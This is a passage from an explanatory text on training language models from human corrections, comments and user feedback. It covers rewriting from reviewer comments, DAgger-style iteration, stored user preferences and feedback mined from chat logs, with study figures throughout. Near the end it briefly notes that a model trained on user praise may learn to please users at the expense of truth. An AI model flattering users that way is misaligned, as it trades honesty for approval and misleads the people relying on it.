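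On the same 146 prompts used to test RLHF-V, the method reduced the share of answers with any error from 67.1% to 44.5% for LLaVA 1.5 7B, with a larger model as the judge. For a 12-billion-parameter model that judged its own answers, the share fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. Both final rates are well below the 55.5% for RLHF-V, which started from Muffin's higher rate of 74.7%. The relative reductions were 34% and 32%, compared with 26% for RLHF-V.

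The paper also compares the two kinds of training data on one benchmark of detailed image descriptions. After training on RLHF-V's human corrections, the model mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in 28.5% of its descriptions, compared with 10.1% after training on the automatically labelled pairs. The corrections were again at a disadvantage because people had corrected Muffin's answers, not those of the model being trained. Still, a developer can label new answers automatically after every update, while a fixed set of human corrections grows less and less like the model's current answers.

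A model can improve by judging itself because checking one claim is easier than writing a whole description without errors. But if it describes a dog that isn't there and also answers "yes" when asked about the dog, the claim passes as correct.

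## Letting the model rewrite from people's marks and comments

RLAIF-V, described in the previous section, used models both to find errors and to label answers. In a less automated approach, a person marks or comments on the faults in a draft, and a language model writes an improved version, here called a rewrite. Developers then train on the rewrite much as they would on a correction made by hand.

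### What a comment saves and what it risks

*Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) gives the clearest measurement of how much time marking saves. Ten people, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, reviewed English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its wrong words. The participants left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, so people who are editing probably change things that were fine. However, a reviewer can't mark a missing word or use marks to show where a misplaced word should go.

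The saving could be larger for code, because repairing a program may mean reading documentation, restructuring and testing, while a comment only has to name the problem and the remedy. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, but they didn't time the two jobs separately. Their annotators took 27 minutes on average to comment on a faulty program and repair it, at a cost of $23.

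The saving matters little if the model misreads the comment. If a reviewer writes "Wrong country, and wrong sea" about the Danube draft, the model might move the river's source to Switzerland, correct the sea but leave the source in Austria, or think "wrong country" refers to the ten countries and change their number. Any of these rewrites could then enter the training data as an approved answer, although the reviewer never saw it.

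Older models often left wrong words unchanged even when people had marked exactly which ones they were. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, gave Llama 13B its own German translations, in which professional translators had marked the wrong words. It changed 15% of the marked words, compared with 7% when the prompt didn't include the marks. The researchers then judged the 100 sentences in which it had changed the most marked words. The changes were right in 67% of the sentences with marks and 32% without. GPT-3.5 changed over three quarters of the wrong words either way, but with the marks it left slightly more of the correct words unchanged.

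By 2025 the large models were much better at this. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave 34 models difficult problems and told them after each attempt which checklist items they had missed. Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% by the fifth attempt, a gain of 79.7 points, while the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 28.7. Without the checklist, even strong models hardly improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five attempts.

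Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, found that models improved less when the comments could not contain the answer. Models had up to ten attempts at each question, and another model, which had the answer but was not allowed to reveal it, commented on their attempts. On competition mathematics, even the best models stayed 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the comments. Newer models should do better on both tests, but the contrast makes sense, because a model that is told what the answer should contain only has to write it, while a model given a hint still has to solve the problem.

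Models fix more errors when the comments are specific. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good answers, then asked it and the smaller Qwen3-8B to improve them. Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of the errors without a comment, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong and 81% when told how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86%, 90%, 93% and 96% in the same conditions. Reviewers who know the correction should therefore include it, since "the Danube ends in the Black Sea" takes only a few more words than "wrong sea".

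### Imitation learning from language feedback

The best-known way to train on comments is imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used it for summaries, and Chen and colleagues also applied it to code. With the Danube question, the summary version works like this:

1. The model writes the draft with the wrong country and the wrong sea.
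2. A reviewer comments: "The source is in Germany, and the river ends in the Black Sea."
3. A language model receives the prompt, the draft and the comment, and produces several rewrites. In the summary experiments it produced five.
4. A language model scores how well each rewrite follows the comment, and developers keep the one with the highest score.
5. Developers use SFT to train a model to give the chosen rewrite in response to the prompt alone.

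The last step leaves out the draft and the comment, so the trained model should get the answer right the first time, without a comment.

For the fourth step, Scheurer and colleagues asked the scoring model whether the new text incorporated the comment, and turned its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" into a score:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. This depends on the question's wording, so the final score is an average over five wordings.

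The theory behind ILF starts from an ideal model that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$. A larger $\beta$ means a stronger preference for high scores, unlike in DPO, where it keeps the model closer to the reference model. Nobody can sample from the ideal model, so ILF samples from the rewriting model and weights the rewrites by their scores. This assumes that the rewriting model was about equally likely to produce each rewrite, which Chen and colleagues justify by the high quality of human comments. For three rewrites with scores of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.4, $\beta = 10$ gives weights of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. ILF makes $\beta$ so large that only the best rewrite counts. Even if all five rewrites misread the comment, the summary version still trains on one of them.

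Scheurer and colleagues collected comments on 5,000 summaries of Reddit posts, and asked reviewers to name only the most important shortcoming of each. An early instruction-following version of GPT-3 wrote both the drafts and the rewrites. OpenAI didn't allow outsiders to fine-tune that version, so the researchers trained the original GPT-3 instead. People then ranked the results against summaries written by humans:

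| Source of the summary | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the drafts | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the unimproved drafts | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on the rewrites (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, with the best of 64 summaries picked by a reward model | 50.8% |

Fine-tuning on the unimproved drafts raised the rate from 22.5% to 27.3%, so more than half of ILF's lead over the drafting model came from fine-tuning itself. ILF's 2.4-point lead over SFT on human summaries could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of 1.7. The large jump in the last row required generating 64 summaries for each one a user would see and picking among them with a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons. Even with the original drafting model's summaries, picking this way did better than any of the fine-tuned models alone. Comments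 and comparisons seem to provide different information, because using both worked best, although the 50.8% comes from a separate evaluation.

The scoring step was weak. People preferred the model's chosen rewrite to a random one 56% of the time. Choosing the longest rewrite would have won 65% of the time.

Good rewrites are easier to pick out when the output is code, because developers can run the program. Chen and colleagues tested CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, on short Python exercises that it had failed in all 30 attempts. In one example, the program was supposed to add up every other number in a list but added up all of them. The reviewer explained this in a comment and said to take the list in steps of two before summing. The researchers kept only rewrites that passed the exercise's tests and dropped the exercise if none did.

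At first CodeGen-Mono could hardly use the comments. Given one worked example, it repaired programs in 2% of attempts, or 0.4% when the researchers paired the programs with unrelated comments. A second copy of the model, trained on 44 repairs that people had made from their own comments, succeeded in 19% of attempts. So people still had to write some corrections before the model could do the rewriting. The second copy produced usable rewrites for 78 other exercises, and the researchers trained the original model on these rewrites.

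After training on the rewrites guided by human comments, CodeGen-Mono's success rate on a single attempt at 100 test exercises rose from 26% to 36%. Training on human repairs of the same exercises gave 33%, and training on the official solutions gave only 22%. When GPT-3.5 wrote both the comments and the rewrites, the rate was 25% at best. The official solutions were correct but included more programs to which CodeGen-Mono assigned a low probability, and Chen and colleagues think it learned more easily from code close to its own. The difference between 36% and 33% is small on 100 exercises, but the rewrites were at least competitive with human repairs. They also had to pass tests, which guaranteed a minimum quality that the summary experiment could not.

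### Repairing one marked fault at a time

ILF uses only the finished rewrite, but CH-Wang and colleagues also trained on the steps in between. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about restaurant reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and AI papers. Four annotators compared pairs of answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and chose reasons from a list, such as "factually wrong" or "too wordy". On average, they highlighted 4.7 passages they disliked and 0.5 they liked per answer.

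The same Llama model then repaired the disliked passages from left to right, one per step. A check based on Levenshtein distance rejected chains in which a step changed too much, and the model tried those again. This turned 277 answers into 1,303 rewrites, each fixing one fault. In the Danube example, one step would replace "Austria" and the next would replace "Caspian", giving two preference pairs. The half-repaired sentence would be the better text in the first pair and the worse text in the second.

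Marking added only 9% to the time for a comparison (455 seconds against 419). It also raised the number of preference pairs per comparison from one to an average of 10.4, though CH-Wang and colleagues caution that the pairs may not all be equally useful. The 9% applies to people who were already comparing answers, so it doesn't show how long marking a single answer would take. Agreement on which exact passages to mark was negligible, so another group of annotators would have produced quite different repairs.

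To compare the training methods, four people judged 263 pairs of answers to 40 new prompts. The table shows each model's Elo score, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The 95% intervals are for each model's difference from the best one. The last column shows the results with GPT-4 as the judge, on 138 prompts.

| Training data | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best | Elo, GPT-4 |
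|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Full rewrites, SFT only | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Comparisons | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| Draft and first repair | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Draft and full rewrite | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
| 277 of the single steps | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All 1,303 steps | 1634 | (best) | 1629 |

The intervals support the claim that training on every step beats the untrained model, and barely support the claim that it beats training on comparisons. They don't show that it beats training on full rewrites. The 22-point gap between 1634 and 1612 corresponds to winning 53% of the time, and its interval includes zero. A developer could therefore use the simpler method of asking for one complete rewrite per answer and probably lose little.

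SFT on the full rewrites did not improve the model here, although it was the whole training step in ILF. For ILF, Scheurer and colleagues had up to 5,000 rewrites and trained a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. CH-Wang and colleagues had 277, written by the same small model they were training, so it may have had little to learn from imitating them. The model improved once they followed SFT with preference training, which also used the faulty versions.

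The choice of loss also mattered. Plain DPO sometimes failed completely on the stepwise pairs, as one might expect when the two texts are nearly identical. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four losses for each kind of data and used results on separate validation data to choose between them. They chose APO-down for all the pairs made from rewrites and DPO for the comparisons. APO-down is meant for preferred answers that are worse than what the model already writes. Its better results on the rewrite pairs suggest that the rewrites were better than the drafts but not especially good, which would also explain why imitating them didn't help.

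All of this comes from one model with 8 billion parameters, the same one that improved little from the checklist in *RefineBench*. A stronger model would probably make better repairs from the same marks, but its drafts would also have fewer faults for people to find.

### Training a critic and an editor

Developers can also use human comments to train a model to write its own. For *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (2023), Jin, Mehri and colleagues collected 1,000 records, each with a prompt, an answer, a person's critique of the answer's good and bad points, and that person's revision. A second annotator reviewed every record. The researchers then trained Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open model, to write both the critique and the revision.

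On 80 test questions, GPT-4 preferred the model's revisions of ChatGPT's answers to the originals 56.6% of the time, with ties counted as half. The figure for human judges was 58.2%. When the model repeatedly revised its own revisions, GPT-4's preference rose to 65.9% after five passes. In tests with three smaller or less well-trained models, the gains grew quickly up to about 600 training records and levelled off from 800. The method did not improve answers on coding, mathematics, estimation or writing tasks. The training records included none of the first three.

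Training the model to write critiques helped only a little. A model trained to draft, criticise and revise won 54.0% of human comparisons against one trained to draft and revise without a critique, and 64.0% against one trained only on the revised answers. Weak critiques may be the reason. When ChatGPT graded the model on answers with known faults, the model's critiques scored 3.2 out of 5 for covering the faults, and only 2.9 for covering factual and logical errors. The model's revisions scored 4.9 for following a critique it was given. The model could follow comments but often missed faults, which is an argument for spending human time on finding them.

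Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project used far more data and separate models for commenting and editing. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B on human comments about some 82,000 answers, and another on about 14,500 human edits based on such comments. At first, the editing model returned around 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments named clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect SFT caused this. Most words in an edited answer come from the draft, so a model that just copies the draft has a low loss on most of the text.

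To fix this, the researchers used edits from the human editors who had ignored the comments early in the project. They trained a reward model to prefer a good edit both to edits like these and to no edit at all. After reinforcement learning on that reward, the model stopped copying the text unchanged.

On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, one round of commenting and editing raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8. Nemotron 70B, a stronger model, improved from 85.0 to 87.0, a gain close to the margin of error. When Nemotron commented on and edited its own answers without special training, it scored 84.6. An editor trained without comments scored 84.5 on these prompts but did better than the full system on easier ones, so comments seem to help mainly when the fault is hard to find.

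### Improving an answer and changing the model

A critic and an editor improve an answer at the time of use, but they don't change the model that writes the drafts, so the critic has to catch the same error every time it appears. ILF and the method from CH-Wang and colleagues instead use the rewrites to train the drafting model. This takes more work at the start, but afterwards the model can answer each user directly, without a critic or an editor.

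Wang and colleagues tried both. With eight drafts per prompt, 16 useful comments on each and a model to pick the best result, their system scored 92.7 on Arena Hard using Nemotron's drafts. It generated about 16 times as much text as a single answer needs. They then collected its final answers to about 22,000 prompts and trained three models to produce such answers directly:

| Model | Before training | After training |
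|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 88.4 |

The last row shows most clearly what commenting and editing can teach, because Nemotron wrote the drafts and the two Llama models were therefore also imitating a stronger model. In that row, training kept nearly half of the 7.7-point gain that the full system gave at the time of use. The 8B model's answers also became more than twice as long, which may account for some of its improvement.

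ILF discards the comment once the rewrite exists, but more recent methods use the comment itself in training. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that keep the comment in the model's input, so that the model also learns how to revise on request. However, it may learn to obey wrong comments too, for example from a user who insists that the Danube ends in the Caspian Sea. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model predict the comment as an extra task during reinforcement learning. The model can learn from every word of a comment, whereas a score for a failed answer shows only that it failed. Comments can also train a reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model learned as much from a grader's comments alone as from its comments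 and scores together. The grader was a model standing in for human experts.

### Checking whether the rewrites did what people asked

Before training on rewrites, an operator can measure how often they follow the comments:

1. Draw 200 rewrites at random from those selected for training.
2. Have the same model rewrite the same drafts without the comments.
3. Mix the two sets, and show a person each rewrite with its draft and comment, without saying which set it came from.
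4. Ask whether the rewrite fixed what the comment complained about, and whether it introduced a new error.
5. Count the rewrites that fixed the fault without adding another, separately for each set.

In Scheurer and colleagues' study, the rewrites chosen for training addressed the main point of the comment 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a single rewrite picked at random. Rewrites made without the comment did so 30.8% of the time, so the model would have fixed about that share anyway. The comments clearly helped, but more than two fifths of the training examples still had the fault that the reviewer considered most important. The 57.4% figure is based on 200 rewrites, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

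Rates with current models are higher. On comments from real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while Qwen3-8B fixed it in 53% and 26%. These numbers are rough because a model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa 0.24). On the planted errors, where the right answer was known, kappa was 0.81. When the comments come from real users, people should therefore judge the fixes, in short sessions because careful reviewing tends to get worse with time.

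The question in step 4 should be about the particular fault, not which version is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a strong model to choose the better of two rewrites in real conversations where only the one made with the comment had fixed the problem. The model picked the fixed one only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen, tending to favour changes of style over the repair.

The rate also shows whether comments save any time. Take the earlier assumptions, 3 minutes to read a 200-word draft and 5 to correct it, and suppose that a comment takes 1 minute and checking the rewrite another. If a share $s$ of the rewrites is usable, then

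$$\text{minutes per usable rewrite} = \frac{3 + 1 + 1}{s}$$

When 89% of rewrites succeed, each successful one takes 5.6 minutes, compared with 8 for a correction by hand. At 57.4% it takes 8.7 minutes, so correcting by hand is quicker. The two methods take the same time at 62.5%. An operator who skips the checking spends only 4 minutes per rewrite but also trains on the failed ones. If the success rate is below 62.5%, more specific comments or a stronger rewriting model may raise it. If neither raises it enough, the reviewers should correct the drafts themselves.

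## Repeating the loop with corrections from users

Corrections address the mistakes in a model's earlier drafts, but retraining changes which mistakes the model makes. Suppose training on the Danube correction works. The new model says the river rises in Germany and flows into the Black Sea, but now adds that it is the longest river in Europe, when the Volga is longer. The old draft didn't mention length, so the old corrections don't cover this error, and someone has to review the new model's answers to find it.

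### Why the drafts should come from the current model

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general argument for systems that imitate an expert, such as a program that learns to steer a car from a person's driving. Each decision affects what the program sees next. If it has only seen good driving, it has no examples of what to do when it is halfway off the road, so one mistake tends to lead to others. A program that errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the situations an expert meets can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it acts alone, instead of $T\epsilon$.

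SFT has the same weakness. During training, the model predicts each word of a correction from the reviewer's earlier words, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words. Ross and colleagues cite a deliberately bad case in which a system learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item. With an error rate of 0.001 and 200 items, their formula gives about 18 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if the errors were independent. Language models often recover from a wrong word, so the effect is usually much smaller.

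Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train the system on the expert's own behaviour.
2. Let the trained system act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each one.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and retrain on everything.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep whichever version does best on validation data.

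With enough rounds, the best version's extra cost over the expert is at most about $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant. $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single version of the system could achieve on all the situations collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

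In a racing game, training a program only on a human expert's driving worked no better with more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the program almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In a handwriting test, which is closer to language, the system read words letter by letter, using its guess for one letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when it was always given the correct previous letter during training, and 85.5% with DAgger.

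The comparison with DAgger supports collecting corrections on the current model's drafts, but it has two limits. In DAgger, an expert gives the right action at every point, including points the system reached by mistake. A user who changes "Austria" to "Germany" in the Danube answer shows the model how to continue after "Germany", but not how to recover once it has written "Austria". DAgger can also keep its old examples indefinitely, because the expert's action is right whichever version of the system reached that situation. A correction is only known to be better than the draft it replaced, so a newer model's output may be better still. Amazon's old translation post-edits, for example, were worse than the new model's own output in most respects.

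### How fast repeated editing could work

Misra and colleagues prove a lemma about what one edit does to a model's answers. For each prompt,

$$\lVert q \circ \pi - \pi^{*} \rVert \;\le\; (1 - \gamma)\, \lVert \pi - \pi^{*} \rVert$$

The current model is $\pi$, and $q \circ \pi$ is the distribution of texts after users edit its drafts. As in the earlier theorems, $\pi^{*}$ is the ideal model, $\gamma$ is the minimum chance that one edit produces the best answer, and the double bars denote distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

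This is called a contraction because each edit shrinks the distance by at least a fixed fraction, $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.3, the model starts at a distance of 0.50, and each retrained model reproduces the edited texts perfectly. Then the distance is at most $0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.35$ after one round, 0.245 after two and 0.17 after three, and it reaches 0.05 within seven rounds. If $\gamma$ were 0.05, reaching that distance could take 45 rounds.

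The proof has two steps. The first uses the balance equation, which says that users are more likely to edit towards answers that are more probable under the ideal model. Summing it over all drafts shows that as much probability flows into each answer as out of it, so editing leaves the ideal model's distribution unchanged. The second step compares drafts from the current model with drafts from the ideal one. Users turn at least 30% of each set into the same best answer, and this shared part cancels, so the difference after editing is at most 70% of the original.

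Each assumption is optimistic:

- Users follow the balance equation and edit in the same way every round, even as the drafts improve.
- Every draft, however bad, has at least a 30% chance of becoming exactly the best answer in one edit. That is plausible for two wrong words but not for a long essay.
- The model learns the edited texts perfectly. If training instead adds an error of 0.03 each round, the bound on the distance levels off at $0.03 / 0.3 = 0.10$.
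- The reference model stays fixed. A developer who resets it to the latest model each round also changes the ideal, which depends on it.

Misra and colleagues trained each model only once, so they didn't test repeated retraining.

The lemma also shows that the ideal model is the steady state of the users' own editing, whether or not the users are right. Suppose the Danube answer can end only in "Black" or "Caspian". In each round, reviewers change 20% of the "Caspian" answers to "Black", and misinformed reviewers change 10% of the "Black" answers to "Caspian". If 10% of answers are right at the start, the share rises to 27%, 39% and 47% over three rounds and eventually settles at $0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1)$, or 67%. If every reviewer believed the answer was "Caspian", the loop would eventually remove the right answer. If reviewers never checked which sea was named, they would leave both versions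 alone, and the share of right answers would stay at 10%.

### Learning from small improvements

Coactive learning asks less of each edit, since a correction only has to improve on the draft. Tucker and colleagues extended Shivaswamy and Joachims' theory to language models. Let $R$ be the user's own score for an answer, which the developer never sees, and $y^{*}$ the best possible answer. The theory assumes that

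$$R(y') - R(y) \;\ge\; \alpha \big(R(y^{*}) - R(y)\big) - \xi$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the gap that the user closes and $\xi$ is an allowance for corrections that fall short or make things worse. If a draft scores 4 and the best answer would score 10, then with $\alpha = 0.25$ and no allowance the correction must score at least 5.5.

The average shortfall from the best answer is then at most

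$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(\text{average } \xi + \text{average ranking loss}\right)$$

The ranking loss measures how much the model loses by scoring its own draft above the user's better version. This loss can shrink as the model learns, but the first term remains as long as people keep making mistakes. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and an average allowance of 0.1 points, the shortfall can stay at 0.4 points however long the loop runs.

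In Tucker and colleagues' algorithm, the model writes drafts, the user improves them, and DPO updates the model after each batch. The updated model then writes the next drafts. Having people improve the drafts would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated the user with a second model, already trained on human preferences for the task. In one version, the simulated user tried several answers and returned the first that beat the draft, even by a little. In another, it rewrote only the end of the draft, and rewriting the last five tokens was enough for the model being trained to learn.

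As the drafts improved, they became harder for the simulated user to beat. In some runs, the researchers had it return its best attempt even if that didn't beat the draft. The share of corrections that were worse than the draft rose above 35% for summaries and 45% for assistant dialogue. Even so, GPT-4 rated the trained model's summaries above the starting model's 67% of the time, the same as when the training data didn't include these errors. With training on error-free comparisons, the rate was 56%. For dialogue, the rate was 59% with or without the errors and 54% with comparisons.

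This tolerance for errors may not carry over to people. The simulated user mostly erred when the draft was already about as good as anything it could write, so many of the wrong pairs probably did little harm. If many human reviewers shared a false belief, their corrections would push every update in the same wrong direction. The rising error rate is also a practical concern, because once reviewers can no longer reliably improve the drafts, further rounds mainly add noise.

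### Storing corrections instead of training on them

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and store what users' edits reveal about their preferences. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a method called CIPHER that works this way:

1. A user asks for a summary or an email.
2. The system finds the most similar earlier requests and the preferences it noted for them.
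3. A language model combines these notes into one description, such as "bullet points, brief", and the system adds it to the prompt.
4. The user edits the draft.
5. If the edit is substantial, the language model writes a new note that explains it. Otherwise the system keeps the description it just used.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on the original versions of the summary and email tasks that Misra and colleagues later adapted, in which the user's hidden tastes depend on the type of document. GPT-4 both wrote the drafts and played the user, over 200 requests per task. The table shows the average number of token edits per draft:

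| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 241 | 156 |
| One description for all documents, updated after each edit | 290 | 134 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 193 | 155 |
| CIPHER, best version for each task | 165 | 42 |
| The user's true preference in the prompt | 33 | 9 |

Using a single description of the user's preferences for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, probably because it applied preferences for one kind of document to all the others. CIPHER did better than putting past edits in the prompt, and needed less than half as many tokens for summaries because a description is shorter than an edited text. But it still did much worse than a model given the true preference. Three people edited a small sample of summaries to match a given preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, and 77% of those written with the true preference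 in the prompt.

Gao and colleagues argue against retraining a model for each user because doing so for millions of users would be expensive and could undo the safety properties that developers tested before release. A stored preference can still mislead a model, but deleting it removes its influence.

| | Changing the model's weights | Storing corrections or preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes effect after training and testing | Can take effect on the next request |
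| Reversibility | Going back to an earlier model also removes everything learned since | Developers can delete one entry and keep the rest |
| Reach | Everyone who uses the model, including on differently worded questions | Usually one user, and only when the system finds the right entry |
| Visibility | Nobody can read off what one correction changed | Users can read and change their entries |
| Running cost | No extra text in the prompt | Extra tokens and model calls for each request |

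These differences suggest using both stored notes and retraining. If one user wants shorter emails, a stored note is enough, and retraining the shared model would impose that preference on everyone else. If many users independently change "Caspian" to "Black" in answers about the Danube, the shared model should be trained on the correction once someone has checked it. Until the next release, the system can use a stored entry to answer correctly for all users.

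### Corrections made in conversation

Chatbot users usually correct an answer by replying with a message such as "No, it ends in the Black Sea", and rarely edit the answer itself. The developer has to recognise these messages as feedback and turn them into training data.

Such messages are common, though estimates vary with the definition. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. It found that 26.5% of messages asked for another attempt with some feedback, while 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth exchange, 83% of messages asked for another attempt with feedback. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a narrower definition and found clear satisfaction or dissatisfaction in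 about 12.8% of WildChat's conversations with more than one exchange.

Shi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, turned the complaints into preference pairs. They used GPT-4 to find signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error, and to summarise what the user wanted. In one version of the data, GPT-4 used that summary to write the preferred answer, and the rejected answer was the one that had prompted the complaint. In another version, the model being trained wrote both answers, using the summary only for the preferred one. This produced 20,281 pairs. Because some users want harmful content, the researchers also instructed the model to make the preferred answer safe and used a moderation filter to remove some conversations.

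Training on these pairs helped, but much of the gain may not have come from the users. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests, the small model Phi 3 improved from 24.3% to 34.9% after training on the GPT-4 version of the pairs. It reached 32.5% when trained instead on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 wrote and judged the answers to prompts from existing data sets. Qwen 2 scored slightly lower with the users' pairs than with UltraFeedback (39.4% against 40.6%). The benefit of the users' pairs was clearer on held-out requests from WildChat, where Llama 3 trained on them beat the UltraFeedback version 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when the judge received a checklist of what the user had wanted.

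Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical. They annotated every user message after the first in 109 conversations, then tested how well GPT-4o-mini recognised feedback. Only 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

They also tested whether the content of a complaint is useful for training. GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models in most of the original conversations, wrote new answers either from the user's request alone or from the request, the old answer and the complaint. The researchers then used SFT to train two small models on 20,000 of these answers at a time. The table shows results with requests from WildChat, where higher is better:

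| Training answers | Vicuna 7B, MT-Bench | Mistral 7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna 7B, WildBench | Mistral 7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with answers that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

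Using the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions. On WildBench, which has longer and more precise requests, it gave the worst results of the three trained versions, and Vicuna did worse than with no training. Liu and colleagues suggest that training a model to guess what users want but haven't said makes it follow precise instructions less closely.

That explanation fits the way the training examples work. If a user points out that the Danube ends in the Black Sea, the corrected answer is also the right answer to the original question. But if the user asks for a shorter answer, or for a label on the y-axis of a chart, the request may be new. Training the model to give the revised answer from the first message alone then teaches it to shorten answers or add labels that nobody asked for. Developers should therefore separate corrections of mistakes from new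 requests. For new requests, they can keep the user's second message in the training prompt.

Praise is an even riskier training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. A model trained on praise may also learn to please users at the expense of truth.

Jin and colleagues got better results from WildChat with much stricter filtering. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise its answers in response to users' follow-ups, then trained it with DPO on the pairs of original and revised answers. The prompt included a description of each user's preferences, taken from earlier conversations. They kept a revision only if a reward model scored it at least as high as the original for that user, and dropped low-quality examples. In an ablation, filtering raised the gain on their user-based test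 from 2.5 points to 23.4.

In the main test, a judge model compared Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. It won 46.3% of the time when the same procedure had it write new answers without seeing the old ones or the users' feedback, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points gained. Ten people who compared answers directly preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time. Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount from 10 users.

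The study's design probably understates the value of feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama but kept the users' messages. A complaint about the Caspian Sea could then follow an answer that already said Black Sea. In a live system, people would respond to the model's actual mistakes. Jin and colleagues expect large gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users, but they trained only on a fixed set of conversations.

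The studies of clinicians' edits at Abridge and translators' edits at Amazon also used stored data. Karimova and colleagues ran a live loop, but with students rather than users of a product.

Coding tools and writing assistants also record whether users accept a suggestion. People sometimes accept a suggestion and fix it later, so it is safer to count an acceptance as an empty edit only if the text is still unchanged when the user saves or sends it. A rejection is less informative because it doesn't show what was wrong or what a better answer would be.

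### Running the loop

A developer who wants to repeat the loop with real users could proceed as follows.

1. **Get consent and protect privacy.** Tell users plainly that their edits may train the model, and let them refuse without losing the product. Tucker and colleagues warn that language models can memorise and leak training text, so remove names and other identifying details before anyone builds a training set. An edited clinical note can contain a patient's data as well as the clinician's, and the clinician's consent doesn't cover the patient. Record which corrections went into which model, because a user who withdraws consent can have a stored note deleted at once, but removing a correction's effect on the weights may require retraining from an earlier model.

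2. **Filter the corrections.** Remove harmful requests, changes of mind and edits that add unsupported facts. Limit how many examples one user can contribute, so that a few heavy users don't set the style for everyone. Have people check a sample of what an automatic filter discards, since it may throw away good repairs, as the model judge in the tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues would often have done.

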